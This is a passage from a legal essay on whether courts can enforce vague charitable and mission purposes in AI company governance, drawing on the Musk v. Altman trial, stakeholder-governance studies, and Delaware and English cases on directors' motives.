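OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity overseen by attorneys general, so *Morice* would not invalidate it. But the legal idea of charity sets only an outer limit. A judge can use it to rule out buying a director a yacht, but not to decide whether releasing a new AI product this month would do more good than releasing it in three months. Judges have reviewed decisions more closely than this mainly where the purpose named something narrow, such as a hospital or a county.

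*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that most American states now allow a "purpose trust", which serves a declared purpose and need not benefit anyone in particular. Anthropic uses one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose a majority of its board, and says the trust's purpose is the same as the company's. Because no beneficiary can sue, the trust agreement has to name someone who can. According to Anthropic's lawyers, it names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Such stockholders might well sue trustees who damage the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let it do something profitable and unsafe. Even a willing plaintiff would have to show a judge what counts as a breach of that purpose.

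### Two masters

Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, made the company-law version of the argument. In 1931 he wrote that managers must use every power the law gives them for the benefit of all the shareholders, much as a trustee would. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied in 1932. He shared Berle's worry about managers who enriched themselves, but he thought the public had come to see a corporation as an institution with "a social service as well as a profit-making function", and that its managers could properly serve employees and customers too.

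Berle answered later that year that lawyers could not give up the stockholders' claim until someone offered "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Otherwise, he wrote, they would be handing economic power to the existing managers "with a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all". His argument did not assume that only profit mattered.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager whom the law tells to serve two masters has been "freed of both and is answerable to neither". He can tell stockholders who complain about a poor year that he was looking after the workers, and tell workers who complain about their wages that he was looking after the stockholders.

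Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, turned this into an argument about incentives. They criticised "stakeholderism", the view that corporate leaders should have discretion to serve employees, customers, communities and others for their own sake. Executives and directors own shares, and stockholders elect the board, but no comparable group rewards them for helping a supplier's workers. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore expected that leaders would not use wider discretion to protect others beyond what suited stockholders, but would use it to shield themselves from stockholders' oversight. They called this a "managerialist agenda". They also feared that voters who trusted companies to look after everyone would stop pressing for laws that did.

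### What directors bargained for

More than thirty American states have had constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of groups other than shareholders. Strine thought these laws changed little. Unions backed them, hoping they would save jobs when companies were sold. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined how directors had used the freedom the statutes gave them.

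They collected every sale of a public company worth at least $50 million to a private equity firm between 2000 and 2019, where the company was incorporated in a state whose constituency statute applied to it automatically. There were 110 such sales in 17 states. They chose private equity because these buyers borrow heavily and pay managers for financial results, so workers have reason to worry. Steven Davis and colleagues, whom they cite, found that public companies bought by private equity firms lost 13% of their jobs over two years compared with similar firms.

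For each sale the three authors read the merger agreement and the documents sent to stockholders. The directors had negotiated seriously. The median deal took nearly six months from first contact to signature, and in 78% of them the final price beat the buyer's earlier offer. The benefits went to these groups:

| Group | What they got |
|---|---|
| Stockholders | A median premium of 25% over the earlier share price |
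| Top executives | A median of $13.1 million per deal, as a group, for their shares, and $8.1 million in other payments |
| Outside directors | A median of $8.1 million per deal, as a group, for their shares |
| Employees | Limits on firing in no more than five deals; a promise to maintain pay, usually for a year, in 68% |
| Local communities | A promise to keep the headquarters in 8%, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
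| Customers | A promise to respect an existing privacy policy, in one deal |
| Suppliers, creditors, the environment | Nothing |

Even the few promises were weak. In 94% of the deals, the agreement expressly barred outsiders, including employees, from enforcing it. The sale of the food company Heinz included promises to keep its headquarters and continue its local giving. Two months after the sale closed, the new owners announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Heinz's home city of Pittsburgh. Heinz's executives had received about $179 million on top of the money for their shares.

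Bebchuk and colleagues considered whether directors had misunderstood the statutes, feared that courts would insist on the best price anyway, needed stockholders' approval, or followed a professional habit of putting stockholders first. They rejected each explanation and concluded that directors were responding to incentives. Protections for workers would have cost the buyer money, which would have come out of the price or the terms the executives got for themselves.

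The study is strong evidence that permitting directors to consider other people's interests achieves little by itself. It is weaker evidence that such permission shields managers, because it did not compare these sales with similar ones in states without the statutes. It also covers only boards that decided to sell. A board that cared a great deal about its workers might have refused to sell, and so would not be among the 110 sales. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that such a board would more sensibly have sold with protections attached, and that the sample should then contain many such deals. This reply is persuasive for boards that cared moderately, but less so for the most committed ones. Most of these directors were also about to leave. Directors of an AI company who release a product will still be there if it goes wrong, and may behave better for that reason.

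### Three replies

Dodd's answer to Berle was that managers would develop a sense of professional responsibility and that the law would follow public opinion. He was partly right. In 1953 a New Jersey court let a manufacturer give money to Princeton University, and the next year Berle conceded that the argument had been settled in Dodd's favour, at least for the time being. But the courts had only allowed managers to be generous, without giving anyone the right to compel them, which was what Berle had asked for in 1932. The evidence from the 110 sales suggests that a sense of responsibility alone does not guide managers once they receive a good offer.

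In a 1999 article on what they called team production, Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued that the point of having a board is that no group controls it. A company needs stockholders, workers who learn skills that are useless elsewhere, and lenders, suppliers and towns that commit themselves to it. Each fears that the others will take the proceeds once it has committed, so they all give control to directors, who act as "mediating hierarchs", settling disputes and dividing what the team produces. Blair and Stout thought the duty of loyalty would still forbid directors from enriching themselves.

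But a mediator has to be neutral, and the outside directors in the 110 sales usually held shares that paid out when the deal closed. Blair and Stout's theory also fits a mission like OpenAI's badly. Their team consists of people who contribute something to the company and can refuse to do so if the board has a bad reputation. Most of humanity has contributed nothing to OpenAI, and a person harmed by an AI system may never have used it.

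Stout also made the strongest reply to this view. She argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that stockholder value is vague too, because stockholders want different things over different periods. For example, one may plan to sell tomorrow while another is saving for a retirement thirty years away. Delaware law accepts this. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the directors of the publisher Time turned down a cash bid of $200 a share to pursue their own plan to buy Warner, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that choosing the time frame was the board's job.

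Stout's reply shows that a vague purpose does not by itself make directors unaccountable. Directors of ordinary corporations also serve a vague purpose, yet Delaware judges regularly hold them liable for disloyalty. Stockholder value is still less vague than the broader purpose, because a judge can at least check it against a share price or a rival bid.

### Ignorance of the good and detection of the bad

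Courts can make those judgments because catching disloyalty does not require them to say what benefits humanity. People who quote the line about two masters often conclude that courts cannot do the first because they cannot do the second.

The first claim is mostly true, though judges can do more than they tend to suggest. In the anti-vivisection case, the tax authorities had found that ending animal experiments would harm medicine far more than it would improve public morals. The House of Lords accepted that finding and denied the society charitable status. So judges will weigh a benefit to the whole public when they have solid evidence and a single question to decide, but nobody has comparable evidence on whether to release an AI product in June or in September.

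A court can enforce the duty of loyalty even when the purpose is vague. If the Bishop of Durham had spent Cracherode's money on a house for himself, a judge could have objected without defining benevolence. ITPA explains that trustees for a private purpose can keep the property without consequence when nobody has a right to complain. The obstacle there is the lack of a plaintiff, not the vagueness of the purpose. A loyalty case depends on who owned what, who received which payment and who owed a job to whom. In *Oberly*, the Kirby foundation's purposes covered nearly everything charitable, yet the court readily found that the directors had a stake in the share swap.

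Easterbrook and Fischel's manager can use one master's interests to excuse a decision that hurts the other only if the decision helps one of them. If he doubles his own salary, neither gains, and he has no excuse. A court could examine many facts about the 110 sales in this way. In 42% of them, for instance, companies changed their executives' pay arrangements in connection with the sale, and a judge can look into why without deciding what the company owed its suppliers.

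A vague purpose does make disloyalty harder to detect in one respect. In an ordinary company, a strange decision, such as turning down the higher of two bids, makes a judge suspicious even before anyone has found a side payment. With a purpose like OpenAI's, hardly any decision looks strange, so a plaintiff must first find the side payment or prove the directors' motives some other way.

Once a judge has found a conflict of interest, a vague purpose can hurt the directors' case. If she cannot tell whether their decision helped humanity, she has to rule against the side with the burden of proof, which is usually the board when a majority of its members are conflicted.

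### The release decision when nobody can enforce the purpose

In Version A of the invented case, no director owns shares, and on this view the plaintiff has nothing to argue. The sentence in the minutes about humanity has no legal effect. A follower of Berle would add that the directors should release the product at once, since the $8 billion is the only thing the law can hold them to. If three months of safety tests matter, the legislature should require them of every company. Bebchuk and Tallarita would also look to legislation. Relying on legislation leaves the public exposed until the legislature acts, but a judge who cannot identify a breach would not protect the public either.

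In Version B, four of the seven directors each gain $8 million. Anyone who treats the two claims as one would expect the same result. A judge who separates the claims could still require the four to prove entire fairness if they serve only the mission. They would find that very hard, for the same reason that the plaintiff in Version A could not prove unfairness.

In Version C, the chief executive's three directors are a minority, so the burden stays with the plaintiff and the purpose's vagueness again protects the whole board.

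## Is the mission specific enough to enforce? The trial of Musk v. Altman

An organisation's vague purpose matters less if a plaintiff can show that he gave money on narrower terms. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors, argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust with its own purpose. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders breached that trust by turning the organisation into a business. In May 2026, after two rulings and a three-week trial, a jury found that he had sued too late.

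### The gifts and the assurances

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk gave it about $38 million, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He paid $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and $12.7 million in rent for its offices until September 2020.

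The cash reached OpenAI first through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor who pays into such a fund gets a tax deduction immediately and can recommend which charities should receive the money, but no longer owns it.

By 2017 the founders believed that donations would never pay for building AGI. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". On 20 September he wrote that he would stop giving money until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked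 for Musk.

Brockman's private notes, which Musk called a diary, also came out during the lawsuit. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he seems to have meant some kind of for-profit company with a social purpose. He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him. He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

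Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case in Oakland, thought a jury could read the notes as showing that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. The notes are weaker evidence that Musk's gifts came with conditions. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had already given most of the money when he received the assurances.

### The for-profit arm and Microsoft

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent. Fortune (2025) explained that Microsoft and other backers would not donate billions of dollars but would invest them for a return. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which limited what investors and employees could earn. The limit was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share only in profits beyond it. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

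Altman had sent Musk a draft of the subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement a few days before it came out. The draft announcement said that investors "should never expect a profit". Musk answered neither message, but when the press reported the news, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the limit was or how much the nonprofit had handed over.

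Microsoft then became the main investor:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could get back |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising by 20% a year from 2025 |

In 2018, before any of these deals, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In February 2022 Altman shared a plan with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk", a risk that arises under rules meant to protect charities.

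### The refusal of an injunction

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He later asked Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit during the case. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win, that he will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that fairness favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest.

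Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk an injunction in March 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had no contract or gift document setting out terms, so he relied on emails, and the early ones were quite general. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." When Brockman described OpenAI's altruistic aims in 2016, Musk wrote back, "Sounds good." Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit. She judged his chance of proving a trust to be a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

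But if there was a trust, she thought everything else favoured Musk. Altman and Brockman had promised at the start not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so it would not be unfair to hold them to its nonprofit form for a while. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when tax-subsidised donations pay for a charity's conversion into a business. Musk had weakened this part of his case in February 2025, when he and other investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets for about $97 billion. The judge still offered him an early trial. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, said in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) that his impression was that she thought there "might well be a charitable trust" but needed more evidence.

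### General and specific gifts

If someone gives money to a hospital without specifying a use, the gift does not create a trust, and the hospital can spend the money on anything within its purposes. If the donor gives the money for one particular use, the hospital may hold it in trust for that use. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that a specific gift would be "a gift to a hospital to support medical research on a particular disease", and that a gift to the hospital generally would not be specific, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*.

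Musk said he had given his money for a specific purpose, to develop open-source AI safely for the benefit of humanity and not to enrich anyone. Before giving anything, he told Altman they needed to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman promised a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). OpenAI replied that these messages only described its purpose, and that Musk, like other donors, had supported a project he liked without attaching conditions.

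It was hard to say which side was right, because OpenAI did only one thing. A gift to a hospital for cancer research covers only a small part of the hospital's work, but a gift to OpenAI for developing AI for humanity covered almost everything it did in 2016.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject the claim without a trial, arguing in part that Musk had no trust to enforce (OpenAI, 2025). She refused in January 2026. She found no case requiring a donor to add conditions when his gift already matches the charity's mission. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, even though medical research is already the hospital's purpose. Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The evidence for this conflicted, so the question had to go to trial.

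Her reasoning in January helped Musk more than the example she gave the jury in May. "Medical research" is a broad field, like AI, but research "on a particular disease" is narrower. A juror who took the example literally might have looked in Musk's gifts for something as definite as a disease, and only the two terms could have met that standard.

Those terms would also have been the easiest part of his claim for a court to enforce. A judge can find out whether OpenAI has published a model's code, or whether a company has shareholders, without deciding what is good for humanity. But the terms were harder to prove than the general aim, on which everyone agreed, because no document stated them as conditions of the gifts. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised only to seek to open source its technology "when applicable", and Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car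 company. The clearest statement of a condition is his email of September 2017, which made future money depend on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. He sent it after making most of the gifts, though it could support a trust over what he paid later.

The parties would also have disputed the size of any trust. A trust normally covers the property the donor gave, and perhaps what the holder gained from it. Musk wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion, about 3,500 times his donations. They answered that OpenAI had spent his money years before. Musk would have had to connect the company's present value to rent and salaries he had paid for in its first years.

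### Whether a donor can sue

Even a donor who has created a charitable trust may not be allowed to enforce it. Under the older American rule, stated in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959), only public officials, fellow trustees and people with a special interest in the trust could sue, and giving the money did not qualify as a special interest. The Restatements are summaries of the law that judges often follow. The *Restatement (Third)* reversed this rule in 2012 and listed the settlor, the person who created the trust, among those who may sue.

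OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the newer rule, but Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. California's Supreme Court had held in *Holt*, the 1964 case about the osteopathic college, that the Attorney General is not the only person who can enforce a charitable trust. In 2005 a California appeals court had let a donor sue the fundraising foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, and the university had not appointed anyone with the right qualifications. Californian judges had since turned to the *Restatement (Third)* for guidance on trusts, and she saw no reason for them to accept it phrase by phrase.

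OpenAI also argued that the donors were the donor-advised funds, not Musk, because he had given up ownership of the money when he paid it into them. It relied on a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court ruled against a man who accused Charles Schwab of taking excessive fees from his donor-advised fund. Gonzalez Rogers thought that case was different because the man had complained about how the fund was run, whereas Musk was complaining about what the charity had done with money he had recommended sending there. She wrote that if donors lost the right to sue by using a donor-advised fund, a large share of charitable trusts would be harder to enforce.

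She also held that OpenAI, which operated mainly in California, could not use its Delaware charter to avoid a California statute on who may sue.

The ruling could help other donors, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and California's own courts need not follow it. It would also help only donors who gave for a specific enough purpose, because someone who gave money for a charity's general purposes has not created a trust and cannot sue as the settlor of one.

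### What the jury heard

The trial began on 27 April 2026. Over 11 days of testimony, the jury heard more than 20 witnesses, including all four founders and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The nine jurors were advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow their verdict, although she had said she probably would. They had to consider three claims: that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

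Musk's lawyers focused on who had become rich. Brockman, who had once wondered how to reach a billion dollars, held a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion. Sutskever's stake was worth $7 billion, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which had made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

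OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit was one of the richest charities in the world because its share of the company was worth about $200 billion. They said Musk was suing because he ran a competitor and had failed to get control of OpenAI.

Neither sum settles whether anyone broke a trust. Brockman's stake gave him a strong reason to prefer the for-profit structure, but a jury would still have had to find that the gifts ruled that structure out. The nonprofit's $200 billion made the charity rich but does not show that it kept to its terms. Likewise, the board in *Queen of Angels* lost despite the value of its proposed clinics.

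Gonzalez Rogers kept AI safety out of the trial as far as she could. Law360 reported that she stopped both sides from arguing about it at length and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions on it. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that she also barred the word "extinction" from the testimony of Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, because she thought it would prejudice the jury. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". The trial still included some evidence about safety, such as Zico Kolter's account of the delays his committee had requested.

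Excluding the subject made sense for most of Musk's case, because jurors do not need to know how dangerous AI is to decide whether a nonprofit has remained a nonprofit. But Musk said his gifts were for the *safe* development of AI. If the jury had found a trust on those terms, it would have had little evidence on whether OpenAI had violated the safety condition. The judge could run an orderly trial about OpenAI's mission largely because she treated the case as a dispute about money and legal form.

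### Too late

The law gives people a limited time to sue, so that defendants do not have to answer for old events indefinitely. In *Musk v. Altman* the time ran from when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Counting back from the dates on which he sued gives a cutoff for each claim:

| Claim | Time limit | Date of suit | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
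| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Microsoft's help with the breach | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

That claim was too late if Musk had known enough before a cutoff date. The defendants could point to several earlier events. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him the subsidiary's terms in 2018. OpenAI announced the subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft's first investment became public that July. In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

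Musk replied that he had accepted reassurances in 2017 and had not objected to the first two Microsoft deals. He said only the $10 billion deal in 2023 had shown him that the charity was gone. Molo called that deal "a horse of a different color" in his closing argument.

On 18 May the jurors deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 a.m., according to Tom's Hardware. They unanimously found that the claims for breach of trust and unjust enrichment were too late. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the breach. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The jurors had answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026).

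Musk lost because he had sued too late, which he called "a calendar technicality". The time limit mattered because OpenAI had raised billions of dollars based on a structure it announced in 2019. But a time limit works badly when a charity changes gradually, and Musk argued that OpenAI had altered "by a matter of degrees". If a donor sues at the first step, the charity can say that it has only set up a subsidiary to raise money for its mission, but if he waits until several steps have added up to something worse, it can say that he should have objected to the first. The evidence that Musk had objected to a profit motive from the beginning helped him show that his gifts had conditions, but it also helped the defendants show that he had known about the problem for years.

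### The state of the appeal

Gonzalez Rogers said she would issue a short written ruling on the dismissal. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By early December 2026 there seem to have been no reports of a written judgment or a filed appeal. In July, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a notice of appeal in a separate suit by Musk's AI company.

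A party can normally appeal only when the trial court has finished the whole case, and this case is unfinished. The judge had split off the claims about the charity and tried them early, leaving Musk's antitrust and unfair competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against him undecided. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal before those claims were decided.

An appeal would be difficult. The judge herself pointed out that when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact (Fortune, 2026), and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact. The advisory jury complicates matters a little because its verdict technically has "no standing" with the higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeals judges would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's own finding, so her written reasons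 for it would matter.

### The donor's trust and the nonprofit's own purpose

The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had broken it, or whether OpenAI still serves its mission. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". Much of the coverage made this point too, but reduced what was left undecided to one question, whether Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's leaders may have had two separate obligations, only one of which depended on Musk.

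The trust that Musk said he had created would cover his gifts, on terms that he and the founders had agreed. The purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is separate. It covers what the nonprofit owns, whoever gave the money, and binds the directors even if Musk never attached a condition to his gifts.

The rule about general gifts depends on the same distinction. A general gift creates no separate trust because the charity's own purpose already governs how it can spend the money. By arguing that Musk had given his money for its general purposes, OpenAI accepted that the money was for those purposes. Even if that argument had succeeded completely, its directors would still have been bound by those purposes, though not by any terms Musk had set.

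Gonzalez Rogers dealt with both obligations in her 2025 order. To assess what the public stood to lose, she looked at the purposes and the ban on private gain in OpenAI's certificates, not Musk's emails. Musk and Zilis also tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf over self-dealing, meaning transactions between a charity and its own directors in which the directors have a material financial interest. California law allows only the Attorney General, certain insiders, and people the Attorney General has authorised to bring that claim. Musk and Zilis had both left OpenAI and had no such authorisation, so the judge dismissed the claim without ruling on whether any self-dealing had occurred.

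The time bar does not settle the nonprofit's own obligations either, because the jury's finding concerned what Musk knew and when. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce those obligations, put conditions on OpenAI's restructuring.

The obligation that survived, though, is harder for a court to apply to OpenAI's decisions than the terms Musk alleged. Those terms would have forbidden specific things, whereas OpenAI's current purpose forbids very little and does not mention open source.

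A donor with more specific written terms than Musk had could still change the outcome in the invented case. Suppose she gave the charity $10 million on the written condition that it use the money only for AI systems that had passed independent safety tests. If the charity spent her money on the product that the board released early, she could sue even in Version A, where no director owns shares. A judge who followed Gonzalez Rogers would let her bring the case, and she would need to prove only what her letter said, where the money went, and that nobody had run the tests. She could not enforce anything if she had given the same sum with only a note wishing the charity well.

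## Can a judge tell a sincere mission judgment from a pretext?

A donor with exact written terms can win without the court examining the directors' motives. Most people who challenge a mission judgment have no such terms, so they have to show that the directors' stated reason was not their real one. Directors seldom admit this, and private notes as frank as Brockman's seldom come to light. Judges in Delaware and England have still had to decide whether to believe the reasons directors gave.

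### Craigslist's culture

Craig Newmark started craigslist in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. It became the most-used classified-advertising website in the United States, but it had only about 34 employees and charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Newmark and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, thought of it as a community service. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010), Chancellor Chandler had to decide whether they had really been defending that idea.

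A third stockholder wanted craigslist to charge for more of its services, and in 2004 he sold his shares to the auction company eBay. Newmark then owned 42.6% of craigslist, Buckmaster 29% and eBay 28.4%. eBay could elect one of the three directors because craigslist used cumulative voting, which lets a stockholder put all of its votes behind one candidate. An agreement allowed eBay to compete with craigslist. If eBay did so, it would lose its veto over charter changes and new shares but could sell its stake to anyone.

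In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site, Kijiji, in the United States. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake in craigslist. eBay's chief executive, Meg Whitman, replied that eBay would be glad to buy the rest of the company instead. Newmark and Buckmaster consulted lawyers for six months. On 1 January 2008 they approved three measures as directors, and two days later they told eBay.

| Measure | Effect on eBay | Standard of review | Result |
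|---|---|---|---|
| A staggered board, with one seat up for election each year | It could no longer elect a director by itself | Business judgment rule | Upheld |
| A rights plan, or "poison pill" | It could not sell its whole stake to one buyer | Enhanced scrutiny | Struck down |
| New shares for stockholders who gave craigslist first refusal on their existing ones | Its stake fell to 24.9% unless it accepted the terms | Entire fairness | Struck down |

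The share issue was a deal between craigslist and the two men who controlled it. They received one new share for every five on which they gave craigslist a right of first refusal, the right to buy the shares before an outsider could. They offered eBay the same terms. But their own shares, unlike eBay's, were already subject to a similar right, so eBay would have given up more for each new share. Chandler held that the price was unfair.

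eBay needed at least 25% of the shares to be sure of a seat on a three-person board. One new share for every five left it with 24.9%, while one for every six would have left it with about 25.4%. Chandler also noted evidence that Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen the ratio to keep eBay below 25%.

If an outsider acquired 15% of the company, the rights plan would have let the other stockholders buy new shares for a fraction of a cent, shrinking the outsider's stake. Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs and start charging for more of the site. They relied on *Paramount v. Time*, in which the Delaware courts had cautiously accepted that a publisher's journalistic culture might be worth defending.

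Chandler did not believe them. They had not seriously tried to show that the culture made money for stockholders, and he called free listings "a sales tactic, however, not a corporate culture". He thought they had chosen the word "culture" because it had worked for Time's directors. There was no evidence that they had weighed any alternative to the plan. The plan also did not fit its stated aim, because the two men had a majority and could preserve the culture for as long as they lived, whoever owned eBay's stake. Chandler concluded that they resented eBay's decision to compete and had adopted the plan to punish eBay.

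Chandler did believe Newmark and Buckmaster's reason for the staggered board, which was to keep a competitor from hearing confidential discussions. Trial evidence showed that eBay's staff passed craigslist's financial figures to the people planning Kijiji, and one of them forwarded a budget with the comment "Look at all that cash!" Newmark and Buckmaster did not know this when they acted, but Chandler still thought the precaution was rational. Under the business judgment rule, it did not matter that they could have protected the information in other ways.

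The judge believed the two men's reason for the staggered board but rejected their reason for the rights plan, although they adopted both on the same day against the same opponent. The reason for the staggered board was an ordinary commercial one and matched what the measure did. The standard of review also mattered, because the lack of alternatives counted against the rights plan but was irrelevant to the staggered board.

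Proof that a board cares about its mission does not prove that it made a particular decision for the mission's sake. Chandler found that Newmark and Buckmaster sincerely thought craigslist should not try to make its stockholders as rich as possible, and he said he admired their wish to serve communities. He held that they could not impose this view on another stockholder in an ordinary corporation, writing that 'The "Inc." after the company name has to mean at least that.' If craigslist had been a PBC with community service in its charter, that legal objection would have lost most of its force, but his finding that the rights plan was a punishment would have remained.

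### What a power is for

English judges often examine directors' motives under the proper purpose rule. Section 171(b) of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred". A director can break this rule while honestly trying to help the company, because the judge compares his purpose with the purpose of the power, not with the company's interests.

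The leading case is the Privy Council's *Smith (Howard) Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974), an appeal from New South Wales. Ampol and Bulkships together owned about 55% of R.W. Miller, which needed capital. Ampol had offered $2.27 a share for the rest. Miller's directors thought this was too low and preferred Howard Smith, which had announced a higher offer. Ampol and Bulkships said they would not sell. The directors then issued 4.5 million new shares to Howard Smith, which cut the holding of Ampol and Bulkships to 36.6% and gave Howard Smith's bid a chance.

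The directors said they had issued the shares only to raise money. Their lawyers had told them that this was the only proper ground, they had matched the size of the issue to the company's needs, and they had nothing to gain personally. After a 28-day trial, the judge still found that their main purpose was to reduce the majority shareholders to a minority. The company's need for money was urgent but not yet critical, and it normally borrowed instead of issuing shares. The Privy Council agreed that the issue was invalid. It said that a court should not question an honest decision about how to raise finance, but may consider how pressing the need really was when deciding whether to believe directors who say they acted only to meet it.

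The Privy Council's approach suits vague purposes quite well, because a judge can find out how urgent a need was without deciding what the organisation should value.

Mixed motives make the inquiry harder, as the UK Supreme Court found in a case about the oil and gas company JKX. Two investment companies that together held 39% of its shares opposed five resolutions at its annual meeting in June 2013. The board suspected a raid, an attempt to gain control cheaply. JKX's articles allowed the board to suspend the votes of shareholders who gave false answers to formal questions about who had an interest in their shares. Six days before the meeting, the board decided that the investors had concealed an agreement, and it suspended their votes.

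Seven directors made the decision, and six of them testified and were cross-examined. The trial judge found that one had mainly wanted the information, one had cared about as much about the information as about the resolutions, and four had mainly wanted the resolutions to pass. Nobody disputed that they were trying to benefit JKX, and the judge said the four had in mind "protecting the company full stop". He set the suspension aside because the board's power to suspend was meant for obtaining information, not for winning votes. The Court of Appeal disagreed by two to one. Lord Sumption (2015), in *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc*, restored the trial judge's decision, and the other four Supreme Court judges agreed with the result.

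When directors had both proper and improper purposes, earlier judges looked for the "primary" one, which could mean the one the directors felt most strongly about. Sumption thought this was the wrong question, because directors have no need to rank reasons that all support the same decision. A director may also welcome a side benefit without acting for the sake of it. Sumption preferred to ask whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. If not, the court should set the decision aside, however many proper reasons they also had.

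This test could have changed the result in *Eclairs*. The trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that the board would have suspended the votes even if it had considered only the missing information. But he did not let JKX rely on this because it had not argued the point in time.

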